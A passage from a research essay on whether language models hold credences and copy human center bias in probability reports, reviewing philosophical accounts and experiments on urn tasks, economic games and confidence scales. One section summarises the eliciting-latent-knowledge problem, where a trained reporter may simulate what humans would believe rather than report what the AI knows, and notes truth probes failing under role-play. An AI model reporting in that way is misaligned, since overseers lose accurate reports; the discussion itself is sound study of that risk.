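The formula assumes that *c* exists. Skeptics reply that a language model only predicts text, so it can't have beliefs about urns. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this wrongly infers how a system works from what it was trained to do. Natural selection favored reproduction, yet people came to track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could similarly help a network predict text. Whether it does is an empirical question, and they propose four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like, each a matter of degree.

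*Accuracy* means that the state is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. *Coherence* means that it follows the rules of logic and probability and doesn't change when the question is rephrased. *Uniformity* means that the same method of reading it works across subjects, such as urns and diagnoses. *Use* means that the model relies on the state to produce its output, which researchers can test by altering the state and checking whether the answers change to match.

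A probe can score well and still fail these requirements. Researchers often look for beliefs with a probe, a small separate program that uses a network's internal activity to classify a sentence as true or false. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined one that scored over 80 percent on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, depending on the setup, so the probe had not found the network's beliefs about such facts.

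A model with center bias, though, still passes the most obvious coherence check for probabilities, which is whether its reports for two complementary outcomes add up to 100 percent. Under the reporting formula, before rounding, credences of 80 percent in red and 20 percent in blue become reports of 70 and 30 percent when *w* is two thirds. The total is 100 percent for any weight, because the pull toward 50 is symmetrical. The total only departs from 100 percent when there are more than two possibilities. If the credences for three urns are 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the model answers a separate yes-or-no question about each, the same weight gives reports of about 57, 37 and 23 percent, which add up to 117 percent.

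Herrmann and Levinstein recognize a more general weakness. On any set of questions with settled answers, many properties coincide with truth, such as "most Westerners believe this", and a state that encodes such a property can be perfectly coherent. A state that encodes "the number a typical participant would write" could also pass most of the tests, because it would be fairly accurate, work across topics, and certainly guide the output.

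Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, are more doubtful. They interpret researchers' statements about a model's confidence literally, as claims about a mental state that helps cause its behavior. They think language models plausibly have such states but find the evidence inconclusive. They worry most that the methods for measuring confidence might fail even if the states exist.

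Verbal reports are suspect because training teaches models to mimic human language, which would explain why a model writes "I'm 70 percent sure" whether or not it has that credence. The numbers also depend on settings that the researcher chooses, such as the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the software draws a token. In the earlier illustration, "80" had a token probability of 0.55 and "70" had 0.25. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, 31 percent of the answers that are either 70 or 80 will be 70. That share falls to 17 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 40 percent at 2, so the frequency of center bias can more than double without any change to the model.

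Token probabilities don't solve the problem, because they apply only to pieces of text. If a prompt asks whether the urn is red, the model spreads its probability over "yes", "sure", "probably" and "unsure". Keeling and Street see no obvious rule for combining a 70 percent chance of "yes" with a 12 percent chance of "probably" into a single number.

These arguments are a convincing warning against taking any one report at face value, but they are weaker against a pattern that links many kinds of output. Smolin and Wilder start from a philosophical view on which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict what it does by assuming that it has the belief and is rational. They treat the belief as a hidden number that each answer or decision reflects imperfectly, and find that one such number predicts the behavior of the most capable models well and that of weak models much less well.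 This doesn't refute Keeling and Street, because they are asking about a cause, and a useful summary of behavior might have no single cause behind it. Smolin and Wilder grant that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

### Role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue instead that a chatbot is always playing a character. Given a prompt that introduces a helpful assistant, the model continues the text as that assistant would. If its training data ends before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, it may say that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues would say the model is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018, who would believe this, rather than expressing a false belief of its own. In their view the underlying model has no true voice beneath the characters, so it makes little sense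 to ask what the model itself thinks.

The model also doesn't have to settle on a character, or on anything else, in advance. If a person asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it needn't pick one. When the person gives up and asks for the object several times, it may name different ones, all consistent with its earlier answers. Similarly, a reported probability might not exist in any form until the model writes it.

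Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating a response to test whether the character is inventing its answer or speaking in good faith, meaning that it is telling the truth according to the information in the network. Invented answers vary much more than good-faith ones. Answers of 50, 65 and 90 to the same urn question would suggest invention. But consistent answers of 70 wouldn't favor a credence over copying, because a model that had learned to report 80 as 70 would be just as consistent.

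The role-play account fits copied reporting best, since a model that plays a participant should have a participant's quirks. It is harder to apply to tuned models, because Shanahan and colleagues write mainly about base models and say that the effect of later tuning on their account is unclear. People also disagree about whether a character can have beliefs. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the view that the characters are real and that it can be useful to treat them as having beliefs that last through a conversation. On that view, a simulated student could have a credence of 0.8 and shade it to 70 when reporting it, as a real student might, and the report would express the simulated student's credence.

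### What is true and what a person would say

Work on AI safety has made the contrast between credence and imitation more precise. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. Its developers add a component, the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people are confident of the right answer. They want a *direct translator*, which puts the AI's own picture of the situation into human terms. They might instead get a *human simulator*, which works out what a person who saw the same footage would conclude.

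As long as the people who supply the answers are right, the two reporters give the same answers in training, so nothing in the training data favors the translator. When the people make mistakes, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them.

In the urn experiments, people err in a known direction. A model trained to match the Pittsburgh students' answers would do better by reproducing their mixture of numbers than by always writing 80, whereas training that rewards verifiably correct answers would favor 80. Christiano and colleagues regard such human error as a hazard, but it is useful here because it makes the two reporters give different answers to a question with a known solution.

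In the urn example, unlike the diamond example, the students probably believed 80 but wrote 70. A simulator of human beliefs would therefore answer 80, and only a simulator of human reports would answer 70. So an accurate report doesn't prove that a model has a credence either. Keeling and Street cite a remark by Lin and colleagues that a model could be well calibrated, meaning that events it calls 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time, just by imitating a well-calibrated person.

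### A credence in a human style

One objection is that imitation and credence are compatible. People also learn from others when to say "probably" and that "about 70 percent" sounds more natural than "71.3 percent". A model could have its own credence and express it in a form learned from human text. In the formula, *c* would then belong to the model, while *w* and the rounding would come from people.

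Some evidence suggests that a model's manner and its internal states can diverge in this way. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, made models speak as historical figures such as Darwin and used probes to measure how true the models internally represented various claims to be. They focused on claims that the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an ether. When only prompted to play a character, Llama 3.3 70B answered every question about its identity in character, but its internal representation of truth changed little. Even training on 300 in-character examples moved the false claims only 5 percent of the way from the average score of false statements to that of true ones, and the model defended them 14 percent of the time when challenged. A more thorough method, which trained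 the character's outlook into the model, moved the claims 12 percent of the way, and the model then defended them 62 percent of the time.

So a model can probably talk like Darwin without representing the world as Darwin did, and it could presumably write like a student while some internal state stays at 80. But these probes separate true from false and don't show whether a network distinguishes 0.7 from 0.8. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes might track something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that truth probes often fail when a model plays a character who rejects the facts, and that they pick up features that are only correlated with truth.

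If the objection is right, a center-biased report can still be informative. Someone who knew that a model's weight was two thirds could undo the bias, converting a report of 70 to a credence of 0.80 and a report of 60 to 0.65. Rounding to tens makes this less precise, since a 70 could then mean any credence between about 0.73 and 0.88, but that range is still useful.

The objection doesn't work if the model copies the content as well as the style. In that case the *c* in the formula is the typical respondent's credence, and undoing the bias recovers what a person would have thought. For example, if a model has stored the date of an obscure treaty and only copies how people talk, it might report a credence of 0.99 as "about 80 percent", and its reports would still rise and fall with what it has learned. If it also copies people's uncertainty, it would answer "maybe 50", and the stored date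 would have no effect on the number.

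## Language models as subjects in replicated experiments

All five explanations presume that models shade their reports the way the Pittsburgh students did, but nobody seems to have checked. A search of preprints found no rerun on language models of the Pittsburgh experiment, or of any other experiment in which participants report an announced probability under a scoring rule. For now, the claim that models share people's center bias rests on related experiments, and in most of those the models don't behave much like the human participants.

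The squared-error test by Yamin and colleagues does state a scoring rule, but its questions are about patients, and the prompt doesn't fix the true probability. The prompts also make it harder to test for center bias, because the rule always appears with a request for the model's "best probability estimate", and every version of the question ends with a sample answer that gives 0.50 to both outcomes. A model influenced by the sample will report numbers closer to 0.50, with or without a scoring rule.

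### An urn task with a payment rule

Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Who is More Bayesian*. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o a task that the economists Holt and Smith had run with 22 people at the University of Virginia. Urn A holds two light balls and one dark ball, and urn B holds one light and two dark. A die selects the urn, and the participant knows the chance that it is urn A, which is one third, one half or two thirds depending on the round. The participant then sees up to four balls from the selected urn and states the probability that it is urn A.

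The payment works like the list of a hundred rows described earlier, compressed into one number. After the participant reports *r*, the experimenter draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1. If *U* is at most *r*, the participant wins the prize if the urn is A. If *U* is larger than *r*, they win with probability *U*. For someone with credence *p*, the overall chance of winning is

*p* · *r* + (1 − *r*²)/2.

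The first term is the chance of getting the bet on urn A times the chance that the bet pays. The second adds up the winning chances for all values of *U* above *r*. The derivative is *p* − *r*, so the best report is *r* = *p*. A report that misses by *d* lowers the chance of winning by *d*²/2, which is half a percentage point for a ten-point error. This penalty is even weaker than the quadratic rule's.

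Mu and colleagues used the laboratory's language in their prompt, including a promise of private payment in cash and $6 for showing up. They asked each model for the number that "maximizes your probability of winning $1000", which is an optimization problem, and never simply asked how likely urn A is. The models could write out their reasoning before answering. Mu and colleagues ran each model at a range of temperatures to imitate a group of different people.

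To calculate efficiency, their main measure, they assume that anyone who reports more than 50 percent would pick urn A, work out how often those picks would be right, and divide that by the figure for someone who applies Bayes's rule perfectly. They also calculate *R*², the share of the variation in the reports that the correct probability explains.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
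| Efficiency (%) | 75.0 | 93.0 | 99.4 | 96.0 |
| *R*² (%) | 0.7 | 41.8 | 88.0 | 63.5 |

GPT-3.5's efficiency was 21.9 percent below the human figure, and GPT-4o's was 3.5 percent above it. The human figure depends on the setting, however. Holt and Smith also ran the task online, where people's efficiency was only 91 percent, so GPT-4 did worse than people in the laboratory but better than people online.

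Neither measure can detect center bias. If the correct probability is 80 percent, reports of 70, 80 and 99 all lead to the same pick, so they all earn full efficiency. If a model moves every report a third of the way toward 50, its reports still lie on a straight line when plotted against the correct probabilities, so *R*² is 100 percent. In the human data, Mu and colleagues classify 45 percent of the 22 people as roughly Bayesian but noisy. The rest gave reports that rose too slowly with the correct probability, which is what center bias looks like on this task. They would still have picked the right urn more often than the noisy Bayesians, because their answers were less erratic.

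The medians are more informative. GPT-4o's median reports were almost identical to the correct probabilities, so it didn't show the compression found in more than half of the people. GPT-4's results are harder to interpret, because its median reports were close to correct in most rounds but too extreme when the correct probability was near 1, whereas the curves that Mu and colleagues fitted to the same data are too high below 0.7 and too low above it. Holt and Smith's design also includes rounds in which the participant sees no balls. The correct answer is then the announced chance, so those rounds are a small version of the Pittsburgh test, but the published scores average over every round.

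GPT-3.5 did make a mistake that psychologists have long described in people, giving the sample too much weight and the prior too little. In a related task, participants only had to choose which of two bingo cages a sample came from. Mu and colleagues had another model, o3-mini, grade 500 written answers each from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 ignored the prior in 82.4 percent of its answers, compared with 1.4 percent for GPT-4 and 0.6 percent for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5's errors were distributed differently from people's. In one round, the correct probability of cage A was about 51 percent. People split between the cages, while nearly every run of GPT-3.5 chose cage B, the answer one gets by ignoring the prior. Across the task, people made mistakes in almost all the rounds, while GPT-3.5 was reliably right on some rounds and reliably wrong on others.

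The later models mostly got better at arithmetic. GPT-4 miscalculated the final probability in 72.0 percent of its answers and GPT-4o in 21.8 percent. That trend fits the view that the departures from Bayes's rule were errors that better models stop making. In a limited test, o1, an early reasoning model, had an efficiency close to 100 percent.

All of these models are now old, and nobody seems to have rerun the Holt and Smith task on current ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares both the probabilities that models write out and their token probabilities with exact Bayesian answers. This can show how large an error is, but one needs human data to tell whether people would make it too. Researchers who have compared models with people don't all agree with Mu and colleagues. *BASIL* (2025) cites earlier work in which models' updates strayed further from Bayes's rule than people's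 did.

### Which human errors larger models keep

In the simplest version of the imitation explanation, larger and newer models should reproduce human quirks more faithfully because they predict human text better. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested twelve models from four developers on sixteen classic questions from psychology and found this pattern on only some of the questions.

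Six of the questions concern preferences. In one, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and a coin flip for $1,000 more. In a matching version, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for sure and a coin flip to lose either $1,000 or nothing. The final amounts are the same in both versions, but most people take the sure thing in the first and gamble in the second. The other ten questions concern beliefs and have correct answers, such as whether a small sample is as reliable as a large one. Bini and colleagues asked each model each question 100 times. They counted an answer as human-like if it matched the usual human mistake, and as rational if it matched what economic theory recommends.

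On the preference questions, answers became more human-like as models grew. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. On the belief questions, mistakes became less common. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two of the ten questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten.

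So copying can't fully explain the models' beliefs, unless they copied something other than the typical participant. Textbooks explain these mistakes and give the right answers, so a model can learn both the error and its correction from its training text. Bini and colleagues conjecture that more data and computation help large models find the statistically correct answers, and that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more like people's, but they didn't test either idea.

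The question counts also make the division look cleaner than it is. When asked to forecast a random series from a chart, the large models predicted the next value about as well as theory allows. When forecasting five steps ahead, the same models made the typical human error of expecting the current level to persist too long. Telling the models exactly how the series worked made their forecasts more biased, whereas this information made no difference to people in the original experiment.

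Center bias could belong with either the beliefs or the preferences. Repeating an announced 80 percent has a right answer, so the bias should fade in large models if it follows the pattern of the belief questions. But many people in Danz and colleagues' follow-up chose flatter gambles even though nobody asked them for a belief. If that is a taste, the results on preferences suggest that larger models may share it. A large model could then report 80 when asked for a probability and still choose the flatter gamble when shown only payoffs. Nobody seems to have tested models on both tasks.

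Bini and colleagues also told the models to think of themselves as real-world retail investors, a cue that ought to matter if models copy people. This lowered the share of rational answers on preferences by 3.9 percentage points and had no significant effect on beliefs. The cue is mild, though, and it describes retail investors rather than students in a laboratory.

### How much the answers vary

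A model can match people on average without showing the variation found in a group of people. In Bini and colleagues' data, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro all gave the human pattern on the $1,000 and $2,000 questions in 100 runs out of 100. In the experiments on people, that pattern was only the majority choice. Perfect agreement among 100 human participants would suggest that they had not answered independently.

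For the most recent comparison of full distributions, *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) wrote 210 pairs of sentences about everyday events, such as "A drought occurred in the region" and "The crops perished". For each pair, 25 to 30 people rated how likely the second sentence was, given the first, on a slider from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each question 30 times.

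The models rarely chose numbers in the middle of the scale, which is the opposite of center bias, at least relative to people. They agreed well with people on events that people thought very likely or very unlikely, and poorly on those in between. This doesn't show that the models were overconfident, since nobody knows the true chance that, say, a drought will kill the crops, and the people may have been too cautious. Some human answers near 50 probably just mean "no idea", as in surveys.

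Gemini 3's answers varied less than people's on every one of the 210 items, and the other models' answers almost never varied more than people's. Kamath and colleagues tried to close this gap on a sample of 30 items. Raising the temperature didn't work, because models often produced endless strings of random tokens before their answers spread out as much as people's. Giving the models different personas helped little. Pooling the answers of all eight models brought the distribution closer to the human one, but a new group of people still matched the original group much better. Part of the human spread may come from the imprecision of the slider, since models write a number instead.

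The lack of variation changes how one should read the averages in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026). Vitali and Banaji reran a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues, in which a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Participants estimate how likely it is that the man is the doctor, then estimate again after learning that one of the two recently performed surgery. Separately, they say what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. One can then use Bayes's rule to check whether the second estimate follows from the first estimate and these percentages.

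People did well at this, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did fairly well. People's answers suggested that some nurses perform surgery, but in 99 to 100 percent of trials the models estimated that exactly zero percent do. If no nurses perform surgery, whoever performed it must be the doctor, so the only consistent second estimate is 100 percent. GPT-4o's estimates tended to be lower.

That shortfall looks like center bias, but it could come from rounding. GPT-4o's median starting estimate gave the woman a 27 percent chance of being the doctor. Suppose that half of doctors and 1 percent of nurses perform surgery. By Bayes's rule, learning that she performed surgery should then raise the estimate to 95 percent. If the model rounds the figure for nurses to 0, the only consistent answer becomes 100 percent, and a sensible 95 appears to be five points too close to the center. Claude's answers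 also depended on the order of the questions. When the question about nurses came first, all 210 of its updated estimates were 100 percent. When it came last, the median was 95. Order had a smaller effect on people's answers.

Vitali and Banaji's title refers to a different finding. In the original study, people who used the base rate of male doctors in their own estimates condemned a "Person X" for openly doing the same, by saying that a man who performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who did. The models also rated Person X negatively, and gave even lower ratings on average. On a scale from 1 to 7, where low ratings are negative, the average was 2.28 for people (SD 1.41), 1.81 for GPT-4o (SD 0.33) and 1.00 for Claude (SD 0.02).

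Vitali and Banaji see a human inconsistency that the models have inherited and amplified. A more charitable reading starts from the models' answer that no nurses perform surgery. If that is true, a man and a woman who have both performed surgery are both certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong. That would justify a low rating for accuracy, but hardly the lowest possible rating for fairness in every run.

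*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Lee and colleagues, 2024) had eight models play the money request game, which needs no probabilities. Two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 shekels and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is safe, 19 beats 20, 18 beats 19, and so on. The 108 people in the original experiment typically chose 17. Across 1,000 sessions per model, nearly all the models settled on 19 or 20, and every model's distribution differed from the human one. GPT-3.5 was the only model whose choices varied more than people's, and they covered the whole range.

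Gao and colleagues also changed the rules of the game, which tests for imitation better than comparing averages does. In one version, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. People chose 19 more often under this rule, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the most advanced models in the study, didn't change their choices. In another version, asking for any number below 20 costs the same fixed amount. People played it much as before, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet changed their choices markedly.

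### Experiments that are already in the training text

Most famous experiments are on the web, along with their results and commentary. A model's training text may therefore contain the question a researcher asks it, which researchers call contamination. This could push the model's answers toward either the correct report or the typical human mistake. Danz and colleagues' paper gives both, so a model that has learned from it could write 80 because that is the right answer, or 70 because that is what participants typically report.

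Gao and colleagues looked for contamination by asking their models to recite the instructions of several games. The models recited the instructions of classic games almost perfectly but couldn't do so for the money request game. Other researchers had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the classic "beauty contest", in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. In the money request game, most models reasoned less deeply than people. Gao and colleagues suggest that memory may explain some of the earlier successes. This evidence is indirect because the two games differ in other ways besides how well known they are, and a model that can't recite a game's instructions may still have learned about its results. One model, a version of GPT-4o, matched the human distribution after they trained it further on the human results.

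Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, which describes how people depart from rational choice under risk, and told them to avoid those mistakes. On three questions drawn from that research, rational answers instead fell by about 29 points and human-like answers rose by about 20 points. If describing a bias in the prompt can produce it, descriptions in the training text might do so too, although the prompt has a far more direct influence on the next token. Similarly, a prompt about the urns that mentions center bias, even as a warning, could create the effect it is meant to measure.

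Researchers often change the surface details of a question to guard against memorized answers. Mu and colleagues replaced the bingo cages and balls with ponds and fish, and found no significant difference in accuracy for any of the three models (GPT-4o scored 94 percent with cages and 92 percent with ponds). That is some evidence against rote recall, but with 100 trials they could only have detected a gap of about ten points or more. The fish version also has the same structure as the original, so a model can still recognize it as an urn problem. Kamath and colleagues built their sentences from a 2011 dataset that is probably in most models' training text. They collected new ratings, so the models can't have memorized the human answers, though they may have seen the sentences.

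### What a rerun of the Pittsburgh experiment could settle

The Pittsburgh finding is a difference between students who saw the payment details and students who didn't. To replicate it on a model, a researcher would need to run the prompt with and without those details. If the model reported 70 either way, it would have a center bias, but unlike the students' bias, it would not depend on the payment details.

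The researcher would also have to make choices that the original experiment didn't require. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve published studies that ran economic experiments on models. Four described a hypothetical payment in the prompt, six didn't, and two did so for only some tasks. Wang and colleagues then varied such details themselves on four models. When they replaced an open question with a list of options, the answers of all four models changed in about half the games. When they put 25 decisions into one prompt, the choices of the two small models became less consistent, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were unaffected. Assigning a persona changed the models' preferences but not how consistent their choices were.

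Replicating the urn experiment involves each of these choices. The Pittsburgh students used a slider, which Healy and Kagel suspect partly caused the bias. A model would type a number, or perhaps pick one from a table that shows all the winning chances at once. The students played ten rounds in a row, and a model could play them in one conversation or in ten. If the model didn't show the bias, the missing slider might be the reason.

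Running the prompt a thousand times wouldn't make up for this, because the standard error doesn't measure how the results would change if the researcher reworded the instructions. Running a dozen wordings 50 times each would be more informative.

A matching result would show that the human pattern carries over to the model, but not which of the five explanations is right.

Finding no center bias in a model would be less damaging to the imitation explanation than it seems. Even with full payment details, nearly half of the Pittsburgh reports were exactly right, so the correct number was more common than any single wrong one. A model that always gave the most common human answer would therefore write 80 for a prior of 80, even if it had learned that answer entirely from people. A model that gave the average human answer would write about 71. A model that reproduced the whole range of human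 answers would write 80 in roughly half of its runs and scatter the rest. This last pattern is the least likely to appear, since tuned models vary so little between runs. An experiment that reports only a model's average or usual answer can't rule out imitation.

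## Changing the scale and the stakes

Even without rerunning the Pittsburgh experiment, researchers can learn about a reporting habit by changing the feature of the question that may cause it. They can study round numbers by changing the scale to run from 3 to 38, and hedging by changing the stakes.

### Round numbers on awkward scales

Dai and Wang changed the scale on which six models rated their confidence. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions, 1,319 school mathematics problems and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. After each answer, they rated their confidence as a whole number. The prompt stated the lowest and highest ratings and defined them as no confidence and absolute certainty.

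On the usual scale from 0 to 100, a few values near the top dominated the ratings. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 for 42.1 percent of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68.4 percent, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers.

The ratings were also too high. When Gemini wrote 100, it was right 79 percent of the time. Rounding can't cause an error this large, because rounding a whole number to the nearest multiple of five changes it by at most two points. The error is also in the opposite direction from center bias, though rating one's own answers is a different task from repeating an announced chance.

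Dai and Wang then changed the endpoints of the scale. The table shows the percentage of ratings that were multiples of five. For comparison, the second column shows the percentage of whole numbers on each scale that are multiples of five.

| Scale | Multiples of five among the numbers (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Llama 4 Maverick (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 21 | 94.2 | 96.5 | 88.7 |
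| 0–97 | 20 | 89.1 | 93.8 | 85.3 |
| 0–73 | 20 | 76.8 | 82.4 | 71.2 |
| 7–79 | 19 | 74.5 | 80.8 | 69.8 |
| 14–86 | 21 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 68.5 |
| 3–38 | 19 | 58.3 | 65.2 | 59.4 |

The preference for round numbers weakens on unusual scales but doesn't disappear. Part of the weakening is automatic, because certainty is 100 on the usual scale but 38 on the narrowest one, and 38 isn't a multiple of five. Gemini would therefore lose most of its round numbers just by converting its usual answer correctly.

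The comparison with 19 percent on the narrowest scale is also misleading, because it assumes that ratings spread evenly over the scale. A model that is 90 percent confident should write 34 or 35 on the scale from 3 to 38, so a multiple of five can be an accurate answer. The scales 0–73 and 14–86 are better tests. Confidence levels of 90, 95 and 100 percent convert to 66, 69 and 73 on the first and to 79, 82 and 86 on the second, and none of these is a multiple of five. Yet between 68.5 and 82.6 percent of each model's ratings on these two scales were multiples of five. The models therefore do prefer multiples of five, but the preference is mostly harmless, since writing 70 instead of 69 on the 0–73 scale changes the stated confidence by about one and a half percentage points.

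Manski and Molinari's survey respondents rounded less near the ends of the scale. Models' ratings were nearly all close to the top end, yet they were still multiples of five. This is only weak evidence against exact copying of human rounding, because the survey respondents were judging events in their own lives rather than their answers to a quiz.

Some models also ignored the scale. On the scale from 3 to 38, 8.6 percent of GPT-5.2's ratings and 21.2 percent of those from Qwen3-30B, the smallest of the six models, fell clearly outside the range. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the usual scale to 60, the ratings bunched even more tightly. The middle 90 percent of GPT-5.2's ratings covered 12.4 percent of the scale from 0 to 100 but only 7.2 percent of the scale from 60 to 100. This drop doesn't fit a model that converted its confidence correctly, which would have kept the figure at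 about 12 percent. It also doesn't fit a model that ignored the new bottom and wrote its usual numbers, which would have raised the figure to about 31 percent because the same 12 points would fill more of a shorter scale.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. All the models' ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better on this scale than on 0–100. On a measure where 1 means that the ratings capture all the available information, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Qwen3-30B from 0.62 to 0.68. The evidence that the scale also makes ratings more accurate is weaker. On the exam questions, GPT-5.2's average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 8.2 to 5.4 points when the ratings were sorted into groups covering equal ranges of confidence, but only from 5.1 to 4.8 when each group held the same number of ratings.

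One set of Dai and Wang's figures looks wrong. Entropy measures how spread out the ratings are, and they report 1.48 bits for GPT-5.2 on the exam questions. But its most common rating made up 40.8 percent of the total and its top three made up 83.2 percent, and any distribution with those shares has an entropy of at least about 1.9 bits. The bunching is too strong to result from this error, but another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

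### Does the frequency of numbers in text explain it?

Dai and Wang suspect that models favor round numbers because those tokens are common in their training text. To support this, they looked at the token probabilities of Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B at the point where each wrote its rating. On the usual scale, multiples of five held 92.4 and 94.1 percent of the probability among the five likeliest tokens. On the scale from 0 to 20, the figures were 67.3 and 69.8 percent. Across conditions, the probability on multiples of five correlated strongly with the share of round ratings (0.93 for Llama and 0.91 for Qwen).

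That correlation is nearly automatic, because the software picks each rating from these probabilities. If round numbers have 94 percent of the probability, nearly all ratings will be round, whether the probabilities came from the frequency of numbers in text, from tuning, or from a credence that the network represents only coarsely. The result shows that the bunching exists before the software picks a token, but not what causes it.

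Testing the explanation would require counting how often each number occurs in the training text, which Dai and Wang didn't do. Raw frequency also predicts the ratings poorly, since the favorites were 90, 95 and 100, and 95 is presumably much rarer in ordinary text than 10, 20 or 50. The explanation would have to rely on how often numbers occur in similar contexts, such as after "I'm confident". That would change it from a claim about tokens to a claim that models copy how people express confidence, since people say "95 percent sure" far more often than "93 percent sure".

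GPT-5.2's share of round ratings on the exam questions fell from 94.2 percent on the 0–100 scale to 61.3 percent on the 0–20 scale, even though multiples of five make up slightly more of the shorter scale's whole numbers (about 24 percent). Dai and Wang attribute the drop to a shortage of common round numbers on the shorter scale. A simpler explanation is that each step on it is worth five percentage points, so a model can write 19 to express 95 percent. A person who rounds confidence to the nearest five percent would do the same, and would have no reason to prefer 15 to 16. If this explanation is right, the 61.3 percent should consist almost entirely of 20s, meaning certainty. If many of the ratings were 10 or 15 instead, the model would be favoring the numerals themselves.

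Raising the temperature barely weakened the preference for round numbers. Even at a temperature of 1, multiples of five made up 88.1 percent of GPT-5.2's ratings on the usual scale. Prompting the model to act as a calibrated forecaster had almost no effect on how well its ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It would be useful to know whether this prompt changed the share of round numbers, since a good forecaster should use finer-grained numbers.

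### Asking for several estimates

One way to avoid rounded answers is to ask for several estimates with weights and average them. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gives the example of a prompt that describes a keen birdwatcher and asks how likely it is that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 2 percent. Asked for five, it wrote 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, and the weighted average was 1.925 percent. The average isn't round only because of the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence about whether the model holds a more precise credence than 2 percent.

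Asking for five estimates makes the reports less extreme. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave 15 model setups a short description of a scene and asked how likely a statement was. Some prompts included an extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. When models gave five weighted estimates instead of one, the share of answers at 5 percent or below, or 95 percent or above, fell in every setup, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points.

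The models also tended to respond less to the extra sentence when asked for five estimates instead of one. With single estimates, the sentence moved the answer in the right direction by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average, depending on the setup. Asking for five changed that movement by −13.7 to +0.5 points. The reporting formula predicts both less extreme reports and weaker updating when *w* falls, because a smaller *w* shrinks every distance from 50 percent. So asking for five estimates may create center bias in models that had none. However, nobody knows the true probabilities for these scenes, so the less extreme answers could also be more accurate.

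Jhang's work on multiple estimates also includes problems with calculable answers, where the method did worse. When models gave several estimates, also asking them for weights raised their average error on Bayesian problems by 2.75 percentage points. Using those weights to average the same estimates, instead of counting each equally, changed the error by less than a tenth of a point. The error therefore rose because asking for weights changed the estimates themselves.

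Jhang also found that smaller response scales made models much less likely to repeat a percentage from the prompt, but raised their error. In the urn experiment, the percentage in the prompt is the right answer, so a model can get it right by writing "80" again. If the experiment were rerun on a scale from 0 to 20, the model would have to convert 80 percent to 16, so a wrong answer might come from a failed conversion rather than a bias.

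The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to round. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, along with 36 other additions to a plain prompt. Four models, now old, answered 100 questions about events in late 2024, such as whether a company would declare bankruptcy. Forecasts made with the warning against round numbers were slightly less accurate, with an average squared error 0.011 higher than a typical level of about 0.21, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

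Rounding to fives or tens reduces accuracy so little that an improvement from the warning would have been nearly impossible to detect. Any harm from the warning would have to come from something else, such as the model putting its effort into picking an unusual number. A test of whether the warning removes rounding should count round numbers.

### How cautious models are with gambles

Hedging requires some aversion to the bad outcome. As the derivation above showed, when people are paid under the quadratic rule, risk aversion is enough to make someone who believes 80% report a number closer to 50%. A model has no use for money, but if its choices between gambles follow a consistent pattern, we can calculate which probability reports would fit that pattern.

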